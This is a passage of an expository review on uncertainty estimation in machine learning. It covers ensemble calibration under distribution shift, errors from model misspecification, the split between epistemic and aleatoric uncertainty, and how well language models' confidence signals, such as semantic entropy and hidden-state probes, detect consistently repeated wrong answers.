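Calibration worsened with every method as the shift increased, and good calibration on the unshifted test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on images with little or no shift but fell behind ensembles as the shift grew. On the advertisement data, it did worse than no correction. Ensembles did best on most measures and tasks, though not on calibration for the advertisement data. About five members gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under shift, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

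The benchmark also included inputs that belonged to none of the classes in the training data. When networks trained on digits received images from a different collection, most methods still gave confident answers. In a test on bacterial DNA, where many sequences came from classes absent from the training data, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

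In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) found a similar weakness in ensembles that estimated properties such as shading at every point of an image. As the researchers added noise, the predictions became clearly worse, but the differences between members did not grow to match. They then trained single networks to give high uncertainty on images with certain kinds of noise and blur. This also helped with other distortions, but they had to supply examples of unfamiliar conditions in advance.

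### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The distortions in the 2019 benchmark were artificial. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including new scanners, hospitals, staining methods and places. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, and classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models did better than those trained from scratch. Combining the two gave the best results overall.

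Roschewitz and colleagues also found an easy way to improve single models. They added unrelated texture images to the data for temperature scaling, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift, though it often worsened calibration on familiar images. The same step often made ensembles worse, which is a reason not to assume that corrections that help separately will also help when combined.

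Earlier networks were usually overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image models were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

The recent models' calibration appeared to improve under shift. As the images grew harder, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which offset the models' initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence, so there was nothing left to offset the fall in accuracy. For EVA, another recent model, scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 at the strongest level of distortion. A low calibration error under shift can therefore result from two errors cancelling, and does not necessarily mean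 that the model has detected anything unusual about its inputs.

Lehmann and colleagues got less encouraging results on satellite and aerial images. They kept 16 image encoders fixed, nearly all of them pretrained, and trained small classifiers on their internal features. Under simulated cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15% at the highest level, where ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. The encoders' calibration ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderately heavy cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the loss. Replacing the final classifier with a Bayesian alternative based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

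The two studies reach different conclusions about ensembles, perhaps because the ensembles were built differently. Lehmann and colleagues' ensembles consisted of five classifiers on top of the same fixed encoder, so all members received the same features and their disagreement could not reveal a fault in the encoder. Roschewitz and colleagues drew members from a pool of models with different architectures or pretraining.

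*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a new method that had a lower ECE than most rivals on distorted CIFAR images at every level of shift. Its developers also used it to fine-tune a language model on one set of questions and tested the model on three others, where calibration error was on average 31% lower than with the next best method. The developers made these comparisons themselves, and lower error under shift does not guarantee good calibration.

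Blur, noise and cloud make images look unusual, which can make an ensemble's members disagree. A radiograph still looks ordinary without the tag that the models used as a shortcut. Good results on distorted images therefore do not show that an ensemble would become uncertain when a shortcut stops working.

### What users want to know

Trivedi and Nord argue that many misuses of uncertainty estimates are cases of what they call construct drift, in which someone computes the uncertainty of one thing and cites it to support a conclusion about another. In molecular property prediction, for example, researchers often report an ensemble's variance as epistemic uncertainty but rarely test whether it has the properties a statistical guarantee would require. In battery research, prediction intervals may fit held-out data but ignore how conditions change in use.

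Physicists distinguish statistical error, which comes from limited data, from systematic error, which is a persistent bias such as that of a badly adjusted instrument. Repeating a measurement with the same instrument reveals statistical error but not systematic error. Trivedi and Nord warn that epistemic uncertainty in machine learning is not the same as systematic error, though people may read it that way. Four networks that all rely on the tag are like four readings from one faulty instrument, so the engineer can't detect the fault from their close agreement.

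Trivedi and Nord's criticism of ensembles needs some qualification. They propose judging an uncertainty estimate by its formal guarantees, its reliability in tests and how well it reflects the structure of the subject. Ensembles lack a formal guarantee, but Ovadia and colleagues and Roschewitz and colleagues found them useful in tests. Conformal prediction has a guarantee, but its 90% holds whether the network reads the joint or the tag. Trivedi and Nord also call construct drift widespread based on examples, mostly from the sciences, without counting how often it occurs.

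Their main recommendation is that users state what they want to estimate, what decision it will inform, which kind of uncertainty they are using and what justifies it. For the engineer, the target is whether a patient at the clinic has arthritis, and the decision is whom to refer to a specialist. If she uses a conformal set with 90% coverage, she justifies it by assuming that the clinic's radiographs are exchangeable with the hospital's. She could not have discovered that assumption from the network's output, but once she writes it down, a colleague who knows both places can tell her that only the hospital prints tags.

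## Errors that lie outside the model's own hypotheses

The four networks that share the tag illustrate a general problem, and the argument behind it has four steps:

1. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty compares hypotheses that a model can express, such as different settings of its parameters or the members of an ensemble.
2. All of those hypotheses may share a hidden assumption.
3. Whatever they share does not vary from one to the next.
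4. The assumption therefore adds nothing to the reported epistemic uncertainty, even if it is false.

The fourth step follows directly from the entropy formula. Most objections to the argument are to the second step, which is a claim about actual models.

### A straight line and a turkey

*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) gives a simple example of misspecification, in which every hypothesis the model can express is false. The data came from a sine curve, y = sin(x) + ε, where the noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.4, but the model allowed only straight lines, y = ax + b + ε, with the same noise. As the number of data points grew from 15 to 50 to 250, the Bayesian posterior over lines narrowed further around one line, although no line is right.

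Suppose the data points are evenly spaced between x = 0 and x = 2π and the prior is flat. The line closest to the curve is about y = 0.95 − 0.30x. At x = π/2, the line's height is 0.48, but the true value is 1. The 95% interval for the line's height there narrows from about ±0.27 with 15 data points to ±0.15 with 50 and ±0.07 with 250, while the error stays at about 0.52.

Under standard conditions, the posterior of a well-specified model concentrates on the true parameters as data accumulate. If the model is misspecified, the posterior concentrates on the parameters whose predicted distribution is closest to the true one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classes the remaining error as systematic because neither unlimited data nor perfectly stable training removes it.

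The error can still appear in the model's noise estimate. White and colleagues fixed the noise at its true value of 0.4. A model that had to learn the noise from the same data would settle on about 0.60, because it would treat the curve's departures from the line as noise. This would raise its total uncertainty, but the increase would count as aleatoric, so a user would conclude that nothing could be done about it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this problem is general in regression, because the learned variance includes the model's systematic error as well as the real noise. It can happen even when there is no noise. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) studies networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. When the labels are deterministic, the "aleatoric" term contains whatever the network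 fails to explain.

In an old philosophical example, a turkey is fed every morning and concludes that it always will be. If it treats each morning as an independent draw with a fixed but unknown chance of food, and starts with all values of that chance equally plausible, then after n feedings it should expect food the next morning with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 0.92 after 10 mornings and 0.997 after 300. None of the turkey's hypotheses includes the farmer's plan to kill it for a holiday, so its confidence is highest on the morning the farmer comes to do so.

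Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, uses the turkey to argue that whatever a model leaves out does not widen its error bars at all. (Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the paper's prose.) The claim is true of the turkey, whose model fits every observation it has made, but too strong for the straight line, where the omission inflates the learned noise and leaves a visible pattern in the data.

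### Young's two regions

In the third example, the model is not misspecified, but no amount of the usual data settles the answer. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) divides all cases into region 0 and region 1. Someone tosses a fair coin once, out of sight, and the result J is 0 or 1. In region 0, every label is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. In region 1, every label equals J. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

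Each label has a probability of 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing J would remove all of it, so the aleatoric part is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. A million labels from region 0 would leave the uncertainty at 1 bit, because they look the same whichever way the coin landed, while one label from region 1 would reveal J and reduce it to zero.

Young also gives a noisy version, in which a label in region 1 differs from J with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, someone who knew J would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the other 0.53 bits of the 1-bit total are epistemic. Data from region 0 don't change the epistemic part. One label from region 1 lowers it to 0.21 bits on average, and two lower it to 0.12.

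In this example, a common definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the common measure of it. An influential 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal defined it as uncertainty that enough data can explain away, while researchers usually measure it by mutual information. In the noiseless version, the measure counts the whole bit as epistemic. The definition rules this out because more training data never remove the bit, so it would have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure.

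Young accepts that "enough data" can mean data of any kind, but points out that reducibility then depends on where the data come from, and that many systems are built on a narrower reading. For example, some respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds.

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Amount in the noisy example |
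|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing | 0.47 bits |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the usual source | 0 bits |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data collected in another way | 0.53 bits |

If the tag rule and the joint rule give the same probability to every label in the hospital's data, the choice between them belongs in the last row. More of the hospital's radiographs would not help the engineer choose, but a radiograph of one healthy knee with a tag would nearly settle it.

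More of the usual data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that an observation Z reduces this uncertainty, on average, by the information it gives about J minus the information it would give about J to someone who already knew the answer. If the usual data give no information about J, the first term is zero. The second cannot be negative, so on average the uncertainty stays the same or rises. In a related example with continuous curves, it rose by about a quarter as the sample grew from 2 points to 32.

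### When an ensemble's disagreement misleads

An exact Bayesian calculation would report the 0.53 bits correctly. Young proves two theorems about why an ensemble may not.

The collapse theorem applies to networks trained on many tasks, each with its own hidden coin. It assumes that the network can express the best prediction from the data, and that only this prediction minimises the expected log loss. It also assumes that training from any seed approaches this prediction with a probability that tends to one as computation grows. The measure of disagreement must be bounded, continuous and zero when all ensemble members agree. Under these conditions, disagreement tends to zero in an ensemble of any size, while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change.

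In the two-region example, a network that cannot know J minimises its loss by giving the label in region 1 a probability of 0.5. Every well-trained ensemble member does this, so they agree. The ensemble would report 0.53 bits of disagreement only if half its members predicted 0.9 and the other half 0.1. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this task, their disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 after 30,000. The members' averaged prediction of 0.5 still has a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but the entropy formula now classifies nearly all of it as aleatoric. A user would think the question could not be answered, even though a few labels from region 1 would largely answer it.

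The inflation theorem covers the opposite situation, in which many solutions fit the data perfectly. It assumes a linear model with more weights than training examples, noiseless labels, random starting weights with standard deviation α, and gradient descent on the squared error in vanishingly small steps. Suppose the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the label 1. Training moves w₁ to 1 but never changes w₂. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, each ensemble member therefore predicts its starting value of w₂, and the variance across the ensemble is α².

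In general, the ensemble's variance for a new input x is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the training inputs. If the true weights come from a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the correct posterior variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's estimate is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct value, and α is a setting engineers choose to make training work. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 models with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and it matched their variance with a median error of 1.9%.

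Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. The inflation formula supports a milder conclusion. Both variances contain ‖Px‖², so an ensemble in this setting would rank inputs correctly from least to most uncertain, and only the scale would be arbitrary. Young acknowledges that an ordinary image network satisfies neither set of conditions exactly, and places practical ensembles between the two cases. The theorems show that disagreement can be far from the true value, which is compatible with the good ensemble results of Ovadia and colleagues and Roschewitz and colleagues.

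### Ensembles whose members use different shortcuts

The second premise fails if the members of an ensemble do not share the false assumption. In *Shifts*, a collection of data with real distribution shifts, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason to use ensembles. They write that even if every member relies on a spurious correlation, the members will rely on different ones, whose effects partly cancel.

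Their own weather experiment shows a small benefit from using an ensemble. Ten models learned to classify precipitation in tropical, dry and mild climates. On new data from those climates, the ensemble was right 68.2% of the time and a single model 66.7%. In snowy and polar climates and at a later time of year, the ensemble was right 46.7% of the time and a single model 44.5%. The ensemble therefore recovered about two of the 22 percentage points that a single model lost, though spurious correlations may not have caused all of that loss.

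Whether an ensemble's members differ depends on the features available in the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with artificial data. When several features were equally simple, networks with different starting weights relied on different features, and combining the networks improved accuracy. When one feature was simpler than the rest, every network relied on it, even though it predicted the label less well than the others. The networks then misclassified the same cases, so combining them did not improve accuracy.

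This tendency to use the simplest feature is called simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves a version of it for small networks under a simplified model of the data. If a straight boundary on one feature separates the classes, the network relies almost exclusively on that feature, even when many others could separate them with a curved boundary. But *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that changing the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, can steer training towards other features.

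Researchers can also force members of an ensemble to differ, as Teney and colleagues did with their penalties. In the 2023 study on simplicity bias, researchers built networks one after another and removed from the data the directions that earlier networks used. These ensembles were more robust to noise. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains members to disagree, so that one might use the colour of a digit and another its shape. It also warns that if members share the layers that extract features, those layers may discard the more complex feature before any member can use it.

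These methods find models that fit the training data in different ways. Disagreement among the models can alert the engineer to a shortcut that ordinary training would have hidden, but it doesn't show which model is right. The methods also don't expose assumptions contained in the labels. If every model learns to predict knee surgery, they will all treat surgery as a sign of advancing disease, whatever part of the image they use.

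### More flexible models

One way to try to avoid the second premise is to use a model flexible enough to include the truth, as a neural network can approximate a sine curve. This removes what Jiménez and colleagues call approximation error, the gap between the truth and the best rule the model can express, but not estimation bias, the gap between that best rule and the rules that training produces on average. Training on limited data requires regularisation, meaning any method that steers a network away from overly complicated solutions, and this can make all members of an ensemble wrong in the same way.

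Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a curve that changes rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation kept the networks from fitting the true curve on the left, where a deep ensemble overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

They then trained networks on 20 freshly generated data sets, with ten seeds each, to measure how much predictions vary with both the data and the seed. An ordinary ensemble trains all its members on one data set, so it captured only the variation between seeds. Every method they tested gave a lower estimate of epistemic uncertainty than this reference, and they advise treating such estimates as lower bounds. This advice can fail, because Young's inflation theorem shows that large starting weights can push an ensemble's variance far above the correct value.

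*Where Does Prediction Error Come From When the Data Is Perfect?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, helps to show how much flexibility can achieve. It examines the gap between model and world that would remain even if the analyst had large random samples from the population of interest, and divides it into five sources of error:

- aleatoric variability, such as the noise around the sine curve;
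- concept-induced inflation, which presumably means error from the way people define the target, as when surgery stands for disease progression;
- misspecification of the hypothesis class, as with the straight line;
- asymptotic estimator bias, a systematic error in the fitting method that unlimited data do not remove;
- finite-sample error, which does shrink as data accumulate.

A more flexible model directly addresses only the third of these, and it may increase the last by allowing more ways to fit a small sample. The decomposition also assumes that the data come from the population of interest, so it does not cover the untagged radiographs at the clinic or Young's region 1, where a more flexible model would not help because the truth is already among the hypotheses.

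*Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty*, by Li, Qiu and Shi, also for the same conference, criticises the usual division of variance into two parts because both come entirely from the model's outputs. It instead defines aleatoric uncertainty relative to the best theoretically possible predictor. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) likewise adds a term for the distance between the prediction in use and the best prediction from the data. Both definitions account for misspecification separately, but an engineer who has only her own model still does not know the best predictor.

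White and colleagues keep the imperfect hypotheses but weigh them differently. Standard Bayesian inference chooses the distribution q over parameters that minimises E_q[−log p(y | θ)] plus a penalty for departing from the prior. This scores each hypothesis separately, so q shrinks towards the single best one. Prediction-oriented inference replaces the first term with −log E_q[p(y | θ)], which scores the averaged prediction. A spread of wrong hypotheses can then do better than any one of them if their average covers the data. In tests on a polynomial and on a model of pollution moving through porous ground, this gave more realistic uncertainties than the standard method. White and colleagues call their study preliminary, and their method would not help in the turkey example, because it learns how far to spread the hypotheses from the data it already has.

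### Checking a model against its data

Even if the four-step argument is sound, it concerns only the uncertainty estimate. A user can check the model in other ways, such as a posterior predictive check, in which she draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a data set from each draw, and sees whether the real data resemble the simulated ones.

This works well for the straight line. If the model were right, the squared deviations of the 250 points from the fitted line would add up to about 248 times the noise variance, give or take 22. With data from the sine curve, they add up to about 550 times the noise variance. The large sample that made the posterior narrow also makes the misfit obvious. If the model had learned the noise level, the sum would look normal, but the deviations would still form a pattern, with points mostly above the line in some stretches and mostly below it in others.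 White and colleagues list such asymmetric deviations as a warning sign, along with intervals that contain fewer observations than they should.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of this kind in physics and sorts them into three families. One family, goodness-of-fit tests, compares real data with samples from the model. Some of these tests train a classifier to tell the two apart, and if the classifier does better than chance, the model is detectably wrong. Others measure how far apart the two distributions are, which the classifier does not show.

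Data splitting checks whether a model that fits one part of the data also fits another. Physicists often split by energy range or by experiment, because a random split tests the model only under the conditions of the training data. For example, a cosmological model fitted to the radiation left over from the early universe predicts how fast the universe is expanding today. The prediction differs from direct measurements based on supernovae and other indicators of distance. Physicists still debate whether the model or the measurements are wrong, which illustrates the review's point that a failed test rarely shows where the error lies.

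In a closure test, researchers check an analysis method by generating artificial data from a known law and seeing whether the method recovers that law. Success shows that the method works if the real law resembles the artificial one, but researchers cannot be sure of the resemblance when the real law is unknown.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues conclude that no test can confirm that a model is correctly specified. Their definition of misspecification is stricter than White and colleagues' because it requires a correct model to have the right causal structure as well as the right predictions. A model can match every observation through the wrong mechanism. Examples are the turkey's model, until the last morning, and a network that predicts arthritis from the tag at a hospital where tags and arthritis always go together. Calibration tests have the same limit. In Young's example, a network that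 outputs 0.5 for region 1 is perfectly calibrated over many tosses of the hidden coin.

The engineer could also train a classifier to distinguish the clinic's radiographs from the hospital's, which requires no diagnoses from the clinic. It would almost certainly succeed, like the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals. But it could succeed by using differences that don't matter to the diagnosis, so she would still have to find out which differences it had detected and whether her diagnostic network depended on them.

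### Data from another source

New data can settle what these checks leave open if they come from the right place, which in Young's example is region 1. For the turkey, it would mean watching another farm through the holiday. A large general data set may contain too few such cases. If one training example in 10,000 comes from region 1, a data set of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case all 0.53 bits remain. Young proves that the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the share that come from region 1.

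Young offers a partial test of whether the usual source could ever help. If its data contain no information about J, adding more cannot lower the epistemic uncertainty, so a statistically significant fall shows that they contain some. In simulations, the test reported such information in all ten runs where it existed and in none of the ten where it did not. If no significant fall appears, the test is inconclusive, because the uncertainty may be falling too slowly to detect. The test also needs an accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young could compute one because the possible hypotheses were known in advance, but an engineer with an ordinary ensemble has only the disagreement among its members.

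New data also have to help distinguish the tag from arthritis. Thousands of new radiographs from a second hospital that tags its arthritis patients in the same way would not help the engineer tell the two apart. She needs radiographs of healthy knees with the tag or arthritic knees without it and, as with a stress test, she has to suspect the tag before she will look for them.

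## Language models that repeat the same wrong answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Training a large model several times to build an ensemble costs too much for most users, so they usually estimate uncertainty from a single model, often by drawing several answers to the same question. Those answers all come from the same parameters, so if training has left a wrong fact in the parameters, every answer can repeat it, just as four networks that rely on the tag all misread the same knee.

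### Reading uncertainty from one model

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. A user averages the logarithms of these probabilities and treats a low average as a sign of error. The average mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that always names Poland as Marie Curie's birthplace may still split its probability among "Poland", "In Poland" and "She was born in Poland", which makes each phrasing less likely.

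A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In another method, called P(True), the user shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model gives to "A".

Other methods compare several sampled answers. A model's self-consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency to raise accuracy by returning the majority answer, and other researchers later used the share as a measure of confidence. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) gives the original reasoning that a complex problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while errors lead to different answers. Using agreement to measure confidence therefore assumes that wrong answers will differ from one another.

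Semantic entropy extends this idea to free text, where two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning. The user samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, usually with a language model that checks whether each of two answers implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares, p(Cₖ):

H = −Σ p(Cₖ) log₂ p(Cₖ)

Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting them equally. Suppose ten equally weighted answers fall into three meanings, with five, three and two answers. The entropy terms are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.46, which add up to about 1.49 bits. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0 bits, the lowest possible value, even if that meaning is wrong.

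*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines questions on which all the sampled answers had the same meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero for all of them, so its AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones is exactly 0.5, or chance. The paper's score uses logits instead, because converting logits to probabilities discards their overall size. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score reached an AUC of 0.59 to 0.67 on the unanimous questions, which is better than chance but still weak.

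### Disagreement without error

Samples can also disagree because a question is ambiguous, even when the model has no gap in its knowledge. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two defensible answers, 256 in total and 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A model that gives both has high semantic entropy.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that uncertainty measures predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability â that a question is ambiguous, along with two error predictors, Eᵤ for unambiguous questions and Eₐ for ambiguous ones, and combined them into the score (1 − â)Eᵤ + âEₐ. A second version adjusts the score of a single error predictor by â. For the Pac-Man question, a predictor based on semantic entropy gave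 a 73.8% chance of error, and the second version lowered this to almost zero. But the classifier barely distinguished the Pac-Man question, which it gave an ambiguity of 0.53, from a question about the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one right answer and got 0.44.

The researchers scored each predictor by how well it let a user discard wrong answers first, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. With the model Qwen3-14B on the trivia collection TriviaQA, the combined score raised semantic entropy's result from 0.64 to 0.76. Using the ambiguity labels themselves instead of the classifier's estimates raised it only to 0.67, so much of the gain may come from something else that the classifier detects. When the predictor already had all six uncertainty measures, the combined score raised the result only from 0.787 to 0.795. Staliūnaitė and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned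 their predictors on the same TriviaQA data they used to report results, which may inflate those results.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite problem, in which the samples agree but are wrong. They produced one answer by always choosing the most probable token, then drew 15 more at random. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

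A model that gives 15 matching answers may still sometimes answer differently. If it gave a certain wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples would match that answer in 46% of trials. The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the sampling temperature, which the user chooses. Tan and colleagues divided the logits by 0.5 before sampling, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Where a single token decides the answer, this turns an 80/20 split into about 94/6 and raises the chance of 15 matches from 3.5% to 40%.

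The researchers counted both types of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets, one whose only errors were self-consistent and one whose only errors were inconsistent, each with the same number of right and wrong answers. One of their detectors was a probe, a small network that learns to use a model's hidden states (its internal activations) to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the science questions.

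| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The fall in semantic entropy's score from 0.88 to 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of these errors. The researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, so these errors have near-zero entropy, lower than that of many correct answers. The other detectors provide stronger evidence because they also got worse, even though they do not compare samples.

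AUC averages over wrong answers, so a detector's overall score depends on the mix of errors. If half of this model's errors were self-consistent, semantic entropy would have an overall AUC of about 0.67, falling toward 0.46 as inconsistent errors disappeared. A team that moves to a larger model could therefore find that its error detector works less well even though the model makes fewer mistakes.

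Tan and colleagues did not establish why models repeat these errors. They suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

### Reading a second model's hidden states

The last row of the table comes from the cross-model probe. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained another probe on the verifier's hidden states. They combined the two error scores as (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂, choosing the weight λ on validation data. This takes less compute than drawing more samples from both models because the verifier processes the answer only once.

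On self-consistent errors, the second probe raised the AUC for every tested combination of model and question set. The gain was 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, and 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse.

Some of this improvement may come from using a better-informed verifier. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, its own probe had an AUC of 0.825 on the science questions. A probe on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.874 alone, and adding the Qwen probe raised this only to 0.879. But a probe on a small Llama model also helped, even though it scored 0.813 alone, less than the Qwen probe. The two together scored 0.845, so each must have contained information that the other lacked.

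The verifier's probe needs only the text of the answer, so a user could apply it to a model whose internals they can't access. They would still need a set of answers marked right or wrong to train the probe.

### High agreement on hard science questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement on harder questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collecting 50 answers for each question they gave a model. About half the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the rest came from a mathematics competition.

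For the science questions, a case is one participant's 50 answers to one question. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases (95% interval 40% to 56%). The model was wrong in 52% of all cases, so a user who trusted only its high-agreement answers would have reduced the error rate by only four percentage points.

Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with each other less often on the same questions but were slightly more accurate, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In a separate comparison, instructing the model to reason step by step lowered this figure from 39% to 28%. Agreement was still somewhat informative about correctness for every model, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. In a simulation, stopping sampling as soon as the answers agreed also reduced the number of samples by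 60% with no increase in error.

Some of the agreement was on an option's letter rather than its content. Ding asked the same 48 science questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for 35%. Fifty answers of "C" may therefore partly reflect the option's position in the list.

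The data have several weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison with recorded versions on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini, although the two were equally accurate. Some of the science questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, which would inflate the 48%. The main results cover only one model family, from 2025, and no models trained to reason before answering.

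Ding also ran an exploratory check on three of Anthropic's newer Claude models, sampling ten answers from each model to each of 48 science questions, without being able to control the sampling temperature. Claude Opus 4.7's ten answers had high agreement on 88% of the questions, and it was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. Overall, Opus got only about two fewer questions right than Sonnet, so the test is too small to rank them.

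Other studies disagree about how agreement compares with other confidence signals. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on Apple devices and found that agreement among five answers beat every signal taken from a single answer, with an AUC 0.19 higher than the best of them on trivia and 0.11 higher on mathematics. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement with three extra samples was the weakest signal for both a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model. All three extra samples repeated the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, but these numbers are too small to give reliable rates. The size trend that Tan and colleagues found might explain the difference if a small on-device model mostly makes errors that vary between samples, but neither study tested this.

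### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The cross-model probe relies on the two models having different weaknesses. Tan and colleagues support this with one comparison, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

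The two studies count different things. Suppose model A makes 100 self-consistent errors. Model B answers 80 of those questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and 12 of its wrong answers match A's. In ten of those 12 cases, B gives the same answer in every sample. Kim and colleagues would divide the 12 matching answers by B's 20 wrong answers, which gives 60%. Tan and colleagues would divide the ten consistent matches by A's 100 errors, which gives 10%. The question formats also differ, and a free-text question allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice question.

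In the example, B is a useful check on A because it gives a different answer on 88 of the 100 questions. On the other 12, both models give the same wrong answer, and a user who takes their agreement as confirmation will become more confident in that answer.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for models with the same developer or underlying design. Shared errors affect the common practice of using one model to grade another. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because the errors they shared with that model counted as correct.

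Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 newer models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each model answered the questions in ten benchmarks five times. For every pair of models, the researchers looked at all pairs of answers with at least one wrong and calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer. In the example above, that would be 12 out of 100 if each model gave only one answer. They then corrected for chance, so that a score of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance and 1 means the maximum.

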